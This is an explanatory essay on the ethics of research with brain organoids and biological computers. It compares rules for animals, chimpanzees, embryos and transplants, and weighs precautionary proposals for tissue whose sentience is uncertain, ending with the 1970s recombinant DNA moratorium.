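Animals cannot consent either, but the law lets researchers do far more to them. The main European statute, *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), covers live non-human vertebrates, including mammal foetuses in the last third of their development, and cephalopods such as octopuses. It applies to any scientific use that may hurt the animal at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle.

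Under European law, researchers may use animals only for the purposes listed in Article 5. The first is basic research, so they don't have to promise a treatment. They don't have to predict what they will find either, because the definition of a procedure includes those with an "unknown outcome". But every procedure has to belong to a project with "a defined scientific objective", so researchers need to know what question they are trying to answer.

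The directive's definition of a procedure also covers creating some animals. Breeding a genetically modified mouse that is likely to suffer needs approval, even if the laboratory does nothing else to it. The laboratory can't avoid review by raising the non-identity problem and arguing that the mouse would not otherwise have existed, though the directive's drafters probably weren't thinking about that problem.

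The work must then meet three requirements, known as the three Rs, which the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using a method without live animals wherever one would be scientifically satisfactory. Reduction means using as few animals as the objective allows. Refinement means changing housing, care and methods to cause as little suffering as possible. Researchers who can choose between species should also prefer those with the lowest capacity for pain and distress.

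None of the three Rs requires the objective to be worth pursuing. A project on a trivial question could satisfy all three by using few animals and treating them kindly. The principle of replacement also assumes that the substitute cannot suffer. Organoids are one of the main hopes for replacing laboratory animals, so the principle gives researchers a reason to make them more like brains. If the tissue became sentient, replacement would move the suffering to a subject that the directive does not protect.

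A public authority judges a project's worth in a harm-benefit assessment. Before the project can start, the authority has to evaluate its objectives, grade the severity of its procedures and decide whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering. Part of the test is that the work "may ultimately benefit human beings, animals or the environment". Nearly any result may ultimately benefit someone, so in practice a good deal depends on how sceptical the evaluators are.

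Some checks don't depend on that judgement. Researchers may not cause severe pain or distress that is likely to last and can't be relieved, unless a government invokes an exceptional safeguard clause. After a project that used severe procedures or primates, the authority must review whether it achieved its objectives. This review would record a researcher's failure to produce the important knowledge they had promised.

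Whether basic research can justify an experiment also depends on the species. It can justify using rats, but most monkeys only if no other species would do. It isn't an accepted purpose for using endangered animals, so researchers need a medical aim or have to be working to preserve the species. Great apes can't be used unless a government invokes another safeguard clause, which covers preservation of the species and serious threats to human health.

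### The chimpanzees

The United States experimented on chimpanzees for longer than Europe did, and its decision to stop is the clearest case of a country deciding that knowledge alone no longer justified such research. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, planned to move a colony of chimpanzees from Alamogordo in New Mexico, where nobody carried out invasive research on them, to a centre where they would be available for experiments. The NIH expected the move to save $2 million a year. Animal rights activists, primate experts and the state's governor objected, and three senators asked for an independent study.

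The Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) found 937 chimpanzees available for research in the United States. Of more than 94,000 active NIH projects, only 53 involved chimpanzees. Over the previous decade, the largest group of projects had studied hepatitis, because human hepatitis viruses infect few other animals.

The NIH had asked only whether chimpanzees were scientifically necessary, but the committee replied that nobody could answer this without considering ethics. Chimpanzees are useful because they are so much like people, which also makes it harder to justify harming them. The research therefore had to offer insights that no other animal could provide and be valuable enough to offset what the committee called its "moral costs". The same reasoning applies to neural organoids.

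The committee proposed three criteria for biomedical experiments on chimpanzees. There must be no other suitable model, and the research must be impossible to do ethically on people. Doing without chimpanzees must also significantly slow or prevent important progress against a life-threatening or debilitating condition. An experiment that revealed something remarkable about the chimpanzee immune system but helped nobody who was seriously ill would fail the third criterion.

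For studies of behaviour and comparisons of genomes, the committee accepted knowledge as a sufficient aim. Such a study had to provide "otherwise unattainable insight" into subjects such as cognition, emotion or mental health. The animals also had to be acquiescent, which means roughly that they go along with the procedure without being forced, and the methods had to be minimally invasive and cause as little pain and distress as possible. Accepting knowledge as a sufficient aim is somewhat at odds with the committee's own principle that the knowledge must be necessary to advance public health. The committee probably required less benefit from these studies because a chimpanzee that willingly solves puzzles suffers almost no harm.

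Most of the biomedical work in progress did not meet the criteria. The committee accepted that a few antibody drugs already in development might still need chimpanzees, and it split evenly on whether a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C needed them. According to Neuroscience News' *IOM Report Recommends Stringent Limits On Use Of Chimpanzees*, the committee's chair, Jeffrey Kahn, said it had found very few cases that met the criteria.

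In June 2013 the NIH accepted nearly all the recommendations and announced it would retire almost 90% of its chimpanzees, keeping up to 50 in reserve. Two years later the US Fish and Wildlife Service classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, so private laboratories also needed a permit for work that might harm them. In November 2015 the NIH decided to retire the reserve colony as well. A law from 2000 had already provided for sanctuaries to house chimpanzees no longer needed for research, a rare example of a government planning for the care of research subjects after the experiments end.

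The decision was a modest moral achievement because it required giving up little research. Cell cultures, modified mice and trials in people could already answer most of the questions that had once required chimpanzees, and the NIH had stopped breeding the animals in 1995. The European Union likewise banned experiments on chimpanzees in 2010, when none of its laboratories had done any since 1999. Hepatitis C was the one area where chimpanzee research might still have brought a large medical benefit, and the committee could not agree about it.

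Some countries had restricted research on great apes on principle earlier. In 1997 the British government announced that it would refuse licences for experiments on great apes because of their mental and behavioural qualities. New Zealand's law of 1999 allows such research only if it is in the interests of the individual ape or its species. If the research is for the species, the benefits must also outweigh the likely harm. This limit resembles the World Medical Association's rule for people who cannot consent, because humans cannot justify the research by its benefit to themselves.

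The Institute of Medicine committee could not establish how many chimpanzees private companies used or for what, because much of the information was confidential. Companies run much of the work on biological computers, so a similar inquiry into that work could meet the same obstacle.

### Embryos

A human embryo in its first two weeks has no nervous system and can't suffer, so the limits on embryo research must have a purpose other than preventing its suffering. The best known limit is the 14-day rule, which forbids researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An American government advisory board proposed it in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. Parliament made it law in 1990, and many other countries followed.

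The usual rationale is that an early embryo is not yet a distinct individual. It may still split into twins until the primitive streak appears at about 15 days. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's long axis will be, and once it has formed, the embryo would clearly develop into at most one person. Warnock's committee also thought the public needed a precise limit, and days are easy to count.

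For the first 14 days of an embryo's development, British law is fairly permissive towards research driven by curiosity. The regulator can license research that aims to increase knowledge about how embryos develop, even with no treatment in view, but the researchers have to show that they need to use embryos. After 14 days the research has to stop, whether its purpose is to satisfy curiosity or to develop a promising treatment for miscarriage.

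*When to create embryos or organoids for research* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025) argues that the rule is hard to defend on any consistent view of moral status. Someone who thinks embryos matter because they are human, or because they could become people, should also object to experiments on the first day. Someone who thinks only present capacities matter should allow research for much longer. Consciousness is unlikely before about the 24th week of pregnancy, when the thalamus and cortex are becoming connected, and conscious pain is unlikely before the 28th.

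They also suggest that people who hold the second view should sometimes prefer embryonic brain tissue to organoids, although many people think of organoids as the ethically easier choice. The tissue is better organised, and more is known about when it might begin to feel something. But they caution against too much confidence about the timing, since doctors once believed that newborn babies did not feel pain.

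Their criticism overlooks that a rule can be a good compromise without following from anyone's principles. In a country where some people think embryos have full moral status and others think they have none, a limit that both sides can live with has some value. The rule also restricted scientists very little at first, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for close to that long until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Researchers have since grown monkey embryos to day 25, and calls to extend the human limit have become more serious now that it prevents work scientists could do.

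Some rules also restrict why an embryo may be created. Many countries let scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment, but the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine forbids creating human embryos for research. Britain, which never signed the convention, allows their creation under licence. Porsdam Mann and colleagues doubt that the difference between leftover embryos and those created for research matters, because researchers use the embryo as a means in either case. Of all the rules here, the convention's ban comes closest to treating the wish to learn from a new human life as a bad reason to start it.

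### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm. These embryo models don't fit the 14-day rule because there is no fertilisation to count from and a model may skip some stages of development. Gaillard (2025) notes in *Bioengineering ethics for the age of microphysiological systems* that it is unclear how far existing embryo rules apply to these models.

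The International Society for Stem Cell Research updated its guidelines in 2025. Researchers who make any three-dimensional model of a human embryo should have a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and an appropriate form of oversight. They must not transfer a model to the womb of a person or an animal. The update also added a ban on growing a model in the laboratory to the point where it might be able to survive as a living being.

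These are a professional society's guidelines and not law, though funders and journals often expect scientists to follow them. They allow a lot of basic science, since the rationale need not be medical, but they don't allow researchers to keep a model growing to see how far it will develop. Researchers have to decide beforehand when to stop, and some end points are forbidden whatever the reason. The same approach would suit assembloids, which also lack a natural starting date, but it would be harder to apply because a viable embryo is easier to recognise than sentient tissue.

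### Human brain tissue in animals

Transplants raise another difficulty, because the experiment may change what kind of subject the researchers are studying. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022) describes how Revah and colleagues at Stanford put human cortical organoids into the brains of rats a few days old that lacked the immune cells to reject the tissue. They placed each organoid in the part of the cortex that handles touch, while the rat's own connections were still forming.

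The rats' blood vessels grew into the tissue and kept its cells from starving. Over three months the transplants grew about ninefold in volume and came to fill roughly a third of one side of the cortex. The human neurons became much larger and more complex than neurons of the same age in a dish. They also connected with the rats' brains, and some responded when the researchers moved a rat's whiskers.

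The team tested whether the tissue could affect behaviour by making the human neurons sensitive to blue light and delivering the light through an optical fibre. The rats received water if they licked a spout while the blue light was on. After 15 days of training, they had learned to lick in response to blue light but not red light, which had no effect on the cells. The human neurons had become part of a circuit that the rats used to get a reward.

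The work had a medical purpose. The team also transplanted organoids grown from the cells of patients with Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and brain. The neurons in these organoids developed abnormal branches, a defect that had been hard to see in a dish. An evaluator of animal research would count this strongly in the project's favour, because the transplant produced information that the organoids alone had not.

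The rats with transplants did no better or worse than others in tests of memory and fear, and the researchers found no sign of epilepsy. This is some evidence that the tissue had not made the rats more capable or obviously ill. But the tests could detect only fairly large differences in a few abilities, and none measured how much a rat could suffer.

Some evidence suggests that human cells can change an animal's abilities. In 2013 Han and colleagues reported that mice with human glial progenitor cells learned several tasks faster than mice with transplanted mouse cells. Glial cells support neurons and influence the connections between them. Researchers therefore can't assume that the host stays the same, although faster learning doesn't make a mouse's mind human. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention the possible effect on cognition as one reason the moral status of such animals is hard to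 determine. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also reports a worry that interest in transplants could increase the demand for laboratory animals, which organoids were supposed to reduce.

The law protects a rat whatever cells it contains, so in one way experiments that transplant tissue into rats are better regulated than experiments on the same tissue in a dish. But evaluators grade severity using what people know about ordinary rats. As with Basl's guppies, care that suits an ordinary animal might not suit one with a transplant. It would also be odd to choose an animal under the rule that favours those with the least capacity for suffering, and then increase that capacity.

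### One device under six sets of rules

None of these rules was meant for the assembloid in the earlier example, which researchers connect to a game for six months with no decision depending on the outcome. The table shows what would probably happen if a reviewer treated the assembloid as a member of each protected group, and compares this with putting the same tissue in a rat.

| Treated as | Is curiosity enough? | What decides it |
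|---|---|---|
| A person who cannot consent | No, unless the research has medical value and the risk and burden are minimal | The subject gets no benefit, so importance cannot make up for risk |
| A laboratory rat in the EU | Possibly | A defined objective, no satisfactory substitute, and harm that the expected outcome justifies |
| A chimpanzee in an invasive US study | No | Nobody with a serious illness would lose anything if the study did not happen |
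| A human embryo in Britain | No | Six months is longer than 14 days |
| A human embryo model | Possibly | A scientific rationale, oversight and a fixed endpoint, which six months could provide |
| Tissue inside a living rat in the EU | Possibly | The same test as for any rat, based on the expected harm to the host |

The verdicts differ partly because the rules protect different things. Rules for experiments on people protect individuals from being sacrificed to a general good, so even a very valuable result can't justify a serious risk to someone who hasn't agreed to it. Rules for animal experiments mostly allow animals to be harmed for a general good, but try to make sure the benefit justifies the harm. Embryo rules reflect respect for human life and a political need for limits that the public will trust, and have little to do with welfare.

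An assembloid's cells are human, which suggests the rules for people or embryos, but if it felt anything, its experiences would probably be closer to those of a simple animal. If sentience is what matters, the origin of the cells is a poor reason to choose the stricter rules. Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum (2025) argue in *Organoid Ethical Typology* that potentially sentient organoids should be treated like other sentient beings in the laboratory. This would still leave open which animal to compare them with, since rats and chimpanzees are both sentient but the table gives different answers for them.

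The comparison with the rat also assumes that a reviewer could estimate the harm. Vets can grade a procedure as mild, moderate or severe because a rat in pain moves, eats and grooms itself differently. An assembloid doesn't do any of these things, so a committee could judge the value of what the researchers hoped to learn but would have almost no evidence about the harm to weigh against it.

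## What should researchers do while sentience is uncertain?

Researchers who can't tell whether an assembloid feels anything still have to decide whether to make one. Some philosophers would stop any work that might produce a conscious system until scientists understand consciousness better. Others would allow it under limits that tighten as evidence of sentience grows. Some critics think the question distracts from harms that people and animals already suffer.

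### Stopping the work

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The ban would cover all artificial consciousness, not only suffering, because a system that has experiences might have bad ones.

Metzinger thinks nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could add a great deal, since they might one day outnumber people, and the change might be impossible to reverse. Nobody can calculate how likely this is without a good theory of consciousness and of suffering, and he considers it unethical to take an incalculable risk of that size. Evolution filled the world with suffering without anyone choosing it, but at most a few million scientists and officials would be responsible for doing the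 same with machines.

Metzinger would lift the ban early or extend it, depending on the evidence. As a starting point, he proposes four conditions that any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. And it must experience those states as real, without being able to recognize them as products of its own processing. On this account, a system that failed any of these conditions could not suffer, so engineers might be able to make a harmless conscious system by leaving one out. Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman made a similar proposal in 2020, but in a later chapter, *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, Edelman questions whether a system could keep the useful functions of suffering without the suffering.

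Today's assembloids probably have no model of themselves, so on Metzinger's account they can't suffer. This won't reassure anyone who thinks a simple creature can feel pain without any sense that the pain is its own.

Metzinger wrote about "post-biotic" systems and artificial hardware, so it is unclear whether his ban would include living neurons on a chip. His reasons apply to them, because he thinks the capacity to suffer matters whether or not a being is biological. But the danger of an irreversible increase in suffering is smaller than with software, which people can copy in seconds. They have to grow every assembloid, and the tissue eventually dies. If the makers of biological computers discovered that the tissue suffered, they could end this by stopping production, as long as their customers and investors let them.

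*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's call for a moratorium is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error, which means treating one kind of thing as if it were another. If the error is attributing humanlike suffering to an artefact, the criticism is less convincing for biological computers, because they contain human neurons, which can support suffering when they are in a brain.

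The word "knowingly" causes a more practical problem. A laboratory that never asked whether its tissue might be conscious would not knowingly risk anything, so the ban could reward laboratories for not asking. Lawmakers could extend the ban to risks that a competent researcher should have noticed, but they would then need an agreed list of warning signs, which doesn't exist.

A worldwide ban also has no obvious enforcer. Metzinger expects little from governments. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and he reports that the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents mainly because of industry lobbyists. He concludes that most of the responsibility falls on researchers. They could agree to stop voluntarily, but this would not bind a company that disagreed.

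In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly advised against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they named this advice the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle and limited it to AIs that might deserve as much consideration as people.

Their main concern is the choice people would face once such an AI existed. If people treated it as a person and it felt nothing, they might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots. If they treated it as a tool and were wrong, they might be guilty of slavery or murder. People can avoid both mistakes by not making such an AI, and usually nothing terrible will happen if they don't make it.

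That last point is much weaker in medicine, where patients may have to go without a treatment. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that the policy might be "quite restrictive" and offer it as a guideline with exceptions. They hope that consciousness research will leave fewer unclear cases. They are also unsure whether the policy should cover AIs that might matter only as much as an animal, because people already disagree about what humans owe animals. A possibly sentient assembloid would probably belong to this group, so only the 2015 version clearly applies to it.

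The policy is also harder to follow with living tissue. A programmer might be able to go straight from a program that clearly feels nothing to one that clearly feels something. An assembloid has to grow, so even one that becomes clearly sentient would probably be an unclear case for part of its development.

### Limits that tighten with the evidence

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch looks for a policy between a general ban and doing nothing. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough about the system to work out what might harm it and how to protect it. Birch thinks people have a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering and should take precautions in proportion to the risk. Systems that are not candidates may still deserve investigation.

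Birch and his colleagues have applied this approach to octopuses, crabs and related animals. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, they assessed the animals against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. Their review influenced the British government's decision to give these animals legal protection, though nobody had proved that crabs feel pain.

Two sensible committees could apply the words "realistic" and "proportionate" to the same assembloid and disagree. Birch accepts that proportionality is partly a matter of values, on which scientists have no special authority. He would have experts judge whether a system is a candidate for sentience, then ask a panel of ordinary citizens which precautions to take. The panel would consider whether each precaution was acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary and consistent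 with how society treats similar cases. This would give the decision more legitimacy, but the citizens would know no more than the scientists about what, if anything, an assembloid feels.

Koplin and Savulescu (2019) propose more specific limits in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*. Organoids that can't be conscious would come under the ordinary rules for human tissue. Research on those that might be conscious would face limits like those on animal research. Researchers would have to follow the principles of replacement and reduction, and give the organoids no more capacity for suffering than the research required. Only a critically important purpose could justify severe and lasting harm. Organoids with more advanced mental abilities would get stronger protection.

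Kataoka and colleagues think advanced abilities will remain distant and give them low priority. They are more concerned about organoids whose experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which they think might come before sentient ones. Ethicists have done little work on whether such organoids would have anything that needs protecting.

Researchers can apply several of Koplin and Savulescu's limits even though nobody can measure how much an organoid suffers. For example, a committee can ask whether researchers could answer their question with a simpler tissue, or with 10 assembloids instead of 100.

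Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas (2025) wrote *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* for organisations that study conscious AI or might create it. Under their principles, an organisation should develop a conscious system only if this would significantly help to prevent the mistreatment of such systems or to understand their benefits and risks, and only if it has effective ways to limit suffering. It should move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and consider consulting outside experts as it does so. It should share what it learns unless this would help irresponsible people make such systems, and avoid overconfident claims.

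These principles are voluntary, and a company that adopted them could still describe almost any product as a contribution to understanding. But they are better than no rules, and working in stages gives outsiders a chance to object before the riskiest step.

### Putting known harms first

Harris and colleagues think worries about consciousness in organoids distract from better-documented problems. They rank the risks of combining organoids with AI by the evidence for each. "Observed" risks, such as contaminated cell lines and biased software, have already occurred in related work. "Plausible" risks are credible, but nobody has seen them in these systems yet. For example, software designed to make an organoid fire more often might stimulate it repeatedly and count the electrical interference as spikes. "Possible" risks, including artificial consciousness, are speculative, with no evidence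 for or against them.

Harris and colleagues think a committee that spends its meetings on what an organoid might feel has less time to address wrong diagnoses and protect patients' data. They also fear that premature laws would lead to unjustified moratoriums and hold back useful technology. They still think speculation can help identify early warning signs, and they would take consciousness in organoids seriously if several indicators pointed to it.

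The amount of evidence for a risk doesn't determine how much the risk matters. A laboratory can be certain that a minor harm has happened and know almost nothing about a serious one. If there is no evidence for or against a risk, its size is unknown, which doesn't mean it is small. Waiting for indicators of sentience also works only if researchers look for them and know how to interpret them.

Harris and colleagues could reply that people can imagine endless risks and can't prepare for them all. This is a good reason not to spend much on precautions for organoids, but it doesn't justify refusing cheap ones, such as leaving pain-sensing neurons out of a device that doesn't need them. Leaving them out takes no money away from animal welfare.

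### An example with 1,000 units

Multiplying the size of a harm by its probability seems like an obvious way to settle the disagreement. Suppose a company plans to run 1,000 identical assembloids for 100 days each, and that each will spend 10 of those days in distress if it is sentient. The expected harm is 10,000 days of distress multiplied by the probability that the assembloids are sentient.

Suppose also that the company uses them to test painkillers, and that by waiting a year it could get a test with no risk of sentience. Waiting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delaying by a year a drug that would spare 1,000 patients 50 days of severe pain each, which adds an expected 50 days of pain. During that year, the company would also test its drugs on 30 more rats, each of which would spend a day in pain. If a day of pain counts equally for a patient, a rat and an assembloid, waiting adds an expected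 80 days of pain in total.

| Probability that the assembloids are sentient | Expected distress from going ahead | Expected pain from waiting | Option with less expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 days (about 14 minutes) | 80 days | Go ahead |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 days | 80 days | Go ahead |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 day | 80 days | Go ahead |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days | 80 days | Go ahead |
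| 1 in 100 | 100 days | 80 days | Wait |

The expected distress varies by a factor of 10,000, although the tissue is the same. The two options are equal when the probability of sentience is 1 in 125, so someone who thinks it is 1 in 1,000 should support the tests, and someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 should oppose them.

One way to estimate the chance that the tissue could have bad experiences is to multiply three probabilities: that a permissive theory of consciousness is true, that the tissue would be conscious if it were, and that its experiences could be bad. A scientist who puts each at 1 in 10 gets 1 in 1,000. A colleague who gives the theory only a 1 in 1,000 chance but agrees on the other two gets 1 in 100,000. No one knows which estimate is better, because nobody has ever found out whether an assembloid was sentient. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can improve their estimates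 by checking whether it rained.

The decision also depends on the other numbers. If the chance of delaying the drug were 1 in 100, the harm from waiting would come to 530 days, and the company should go ahead even if the probability of sentience were 1 in 100. It should also go ahead at that probability of sentience if a day of an assembloid's distress were only a tenth as bad as a patient's. The rats' pain is the most certain item in the calculation, because hardly anyone doubts that rats can feel it.

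An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread across possible outcomes. The assembloids are identical, so probably all of them are sentient or none are. If the chance of sentience is 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance of no distress and a 1% chance of 10,000 days of it. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters might refuse that risk, even if the average looked acceptable.

Now suppose the company uses the same 1,000 assembloids for computing. Waiting would hurt no patients and use no extra rats, so going ahead would cause more expected suffering than waiting at every probability in the table. At a probability of one in a million, the difference is less than a second of expected distress per assembloid, which a small benefit to customers might outweigh. At 1 in 100, it is more than two hours. Success would also make the problem bigger, because a company would want to sell as many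 computers as it could, while a drug test might need only a fixed number of assembloids.

Taking very small probabilities of sentience at face value can mislead researchers. A billion units, each with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience, have the same expected harm as 1,000 units that are certainly sentient. The same reasoning could make people worry about billions of laptops. Birch avoids this by asking whether there is evidence for a realistic possibility of sentience, without putting a number on it. But researchers could then treat two systems with almost the same evidence very differently if one fell just below the threshold.

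The calculation is most useful when its result hardly depends on the estimated probability of sentience. A precaution that has almost no downside is worth taking even if that probability is very low, but one that keeps a good treatment from many patients needs much better evidence of sentience.

### Learning which tissue can feel

To find out which tissue is sentient, researchers may have to do the experiments people are worried about and make tissue that could be sentient. Metzinger sees this problem in his own proposal and warns of a "diabolic dialectic" in which the research needed to prevent artificial suffering ends up creating it for the first time.

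Researchers can learn a good deal from studies that create no new minds, so it makes sense to do these first. Metzinger's ban would still allow them. For example, researchers can test possible signs of consciousness in volunteers under anaesthesia, some of whom say afterwards that they were dreaming. If a sign often fails in people who can describe their experiences, there is little reason to rely on it in an assembloid. Researchers can also study surgically removed brain tissue.

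A sign that works in adults might mislead researchers when they apply it to tissue with a different structure, so they may eventually want to check it on an assembloid that might be sentient. They could make 5 assembloids and keep them for 10 days, instead of the company's 1,000 for 100 days. The total would be 50 days of assembloid life instead of 100,000. If the probability of sentience and the share of time in distress stayed the same, the expected harm would be 2,000 times smaller.

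That might be justified by a result that would stop the company from running the other 1,000. No current test can show that an assembloid feels nothing, so researchers might do better to ask which regions the sign of consciousness depends on. They could add or remove one region at a time and see when the sign appeared or disappeared. Engineers who wanted to be cautious would then know which region to leave out.

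Butlin and Lappas's idea of working in stages suits this kind of research, but each new assembloid is only slightly more complex than the last, so researchers may never reach a step that seems big enough to refuse. Before starting, they could write down which result would end the series, and they could give someone outside the laboratory the power to end it.

Research on the physical basis of suffering could also help people cause more of it, a warning Metzinger credits to Magnus Vinding, who writes about suffering. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exact methods, but keeping the signs of suffering secret would make it harder for well-meaning researchers to notice them.

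### Where to draw the line

Several of these policies need a threshold at which the rules change. The simplest would be a limit on the number of cells, because anyone can estimate it. A limit of a million neurons, about as many as in a bee's brain, would apply to the largest organoids, but also to a flat culture of the same size with very little structure. It would miss smaller tissue that is better organised, even though a fruit fly can fly, find food and court a mate with only about 140,000 neurons. Engineers could also join many small organoids into an assembloid, so the rule would have to count all the neurons in it.

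Koplin and Savulescu suggest treating an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles a fetal brain at about 20 weeks. This is cautious, since a fetus is unlikely to be conscious before about 24 weeks. But an organoid made only of cortex might reach the 20-week stage without the other brain regions a fetus has, so the limit could restrict harmless work. An assembloid might have parts of different ages, or connections that no fetus has. If those connections let it feel something earlier, the limit could come too late. Kataoka and colleagues point out that human tissue matures further inside an animal than in a dish. They think consciousness in organoids will probably appear first in transplants, so a timetable based on tissue in dishes might be too late for transplanted organoids.

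Under a brainstem rule proposed by Birch, an organoid would become a sentience candidate if it grew a working brainstem, or connected to one, that controlled its arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. This rule would protect quite simple tissue if, as Merker argues, the basis of consciousness lies in the midbrain. Researchers may have to apply it fairly soon. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions organoids from 2025 that combine tissue like the cerebrum, midbrain and hindbrain with cells that form blood vessels. Such tissue alone wouldn't meet Birch's rule, because the brainstem would also have to work.

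The brainstem rule would miss any consciousness that needs only the cortex and thalamus. For example, the pain-pathway assembloid that Kim and colleagues built has tissue resembling both but no brainstem, so the rule would not count it as a sentience candidate, however closely its signals resembled those of a person in pain.

Sustained oscillations would be easier to check, since biological computers already have electrodes that record activity. But the Nuffield Council notes that brains as different as those of flies and humans have them, so they can't show how complex a system is. They aren't a clear sign of consciousness in people either. Strong, regular waves are typical of deep sleep and some seizures, while cortical activity in an awake person looks much less regular. A limit based on regular waves could stop work on a culture that was having something like a seizure and miss one that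 behaved more like an awake brain.

Researchers could also protect tissue that resembles an animal people already consider sentient. Participants at the Asilomar Conference suggested comparing organoids with simple animals in this way. This would treat similar tissue consistently, but without behaviour to observe, researchers would have to rely on the tissue's structure and activity. They might overlook a mind unlike any animal's, which engineers could create by accident when connecting brain regions in new ways.

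None of these limits is good enough on its own for deciding when research should stop. The Asilomar participants proposed using combinations of size, complexity and function to decide when a project needs a full ethical review, but did not set exact levels. A committee can set the level for a review quite low, because an unnecessary review only takes some time, but it needs stronger reasons to forbid an experiment.

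The Nuffield Council adds that the aim of the research may affect how likely sentience is, such as when researchers want to reproduce responses to pain. Considering the aim would bring Kim's assembloid to a committee's attention, which the brainstem rule would not do. Another advantage is that researchers know their aim before they grow anything.

### Three experiments

The table applies each position to three experiments. In the first, a flat culture plays a simple game. In the second, a company computes with an assembloid that has a pain pathway, like the one Kim and colleagues made. In the third, researchers use the same kind of assembloid to test a painkiller. The answers are interpretations, because most of these writers did not discuss these cases.

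| Position | Flat culture playing a game | Pain-pathway assembloid for computing | Same assembloid for testing a painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | Probably go ahead | Stop, if the ban covers living tissue | Stop, for the same reason |
| Schwitzgebel and Garza's 2015 policy | Go ahead | Avoid if its status is unclear | Avoid, though the benefit might justify an exception |
| Birch | Go ahead | Not a candidate under the brainstem rule, but worth investigating | The same |
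| Koplin and Savulescu | Go ahead under ordinary tissue rules | Stop if it might be conscious, since other tissue would do | Go ahead if no simpler tissue would do, with as few as possible |
| Butlin and Lappas | Go ahead without claiming that it is conscious | Stop if it is likely to be conscious | Unclear, since the aim is to test a drug and not to study consciousness |
| Harris and colleagues | Go ahead | Go ahead, but deal with known risks | Go ahead, but check that the results apply to patients |

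Almost everyone would allow research on the flat culture, since few theories give any reason to think it feels anything. Under integrated information theory, there is a small chance that it does, but no reason to think playing a game is worse for it than sitting in a dish.

The case for restricting the computer is much stronger, and it holds whether the probability of sentience is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Electrodes can send signals straight to the other neurons, so the device doesn't need cells that detect harmful stimuli. The company would lose little or nothing by leaving them out. This would remove the most obvious source of suffering, though it would not rule out every kind.

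A company might want to keep the pain pathway if it helped the system learn. Metzinger warns that suffering could become commercially attractive in AI if a system learned faster when it had something it badly wanted to avoid. If a company had evidence that pain neurons improved a biological computer for this reason, it would also have reason to suspect that the computer was suffering. Faster learning wouldn't prove it, since a signal can change how neurons behave without feeling bad. But the company would be relying on the same feature that raised the concern, when it could use a different training signal.

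The painkiller test is the hardest case because researchers need the pathway to see whether the drug works. If they give it up, they may have to use more rats or wait longer to help patients. Patient advocates at the Asilomar Conference said they did not want organoid research to slow down, though they also wanted good oversight. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes how researchers could use organoids to test fewer drugs on animals, but adds that people disagree about how many animals organoids will spare.

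Researchers may be able to test some painkillers on a simpler model than the full assembloid. Many painkillers act on sensory neurons or the spinal cord, and a model with only those two parts might be enough to test them. It would have no cortex or thalamus, so under most theories it would be much less likely to feel anything. The full assembloid would be justified only for a drug that acts on the brain, or if the simpler model had given misleading results. Researchers could then use a few assembloids for a short time and keep the painful stimulus as brief as the test allowed.

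## What have fields that risk catastrophe done about exploratory work?

Biologists and physicists have also had to decide about experiments whose worst outcome they couldn't rule out. In five such cases since the 1970s, people raised the alarm before anyone was known to have been harmed. Some scientists stopped voluntarily, governments stopped others by withholding funding, and particle physicists reviewed the danger and continued. Most of the danger was to the public. An experiment on a sentient assembloid would mainly endanger the assembloid, so some of the precautions used in other fields wouldn't protect it.

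### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg put the experiment off because colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people.

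In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed restricted rooms, safety cabinets and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A few, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, had to wait. In 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines for the research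 it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the work came to seem less dangerous than people had feared.

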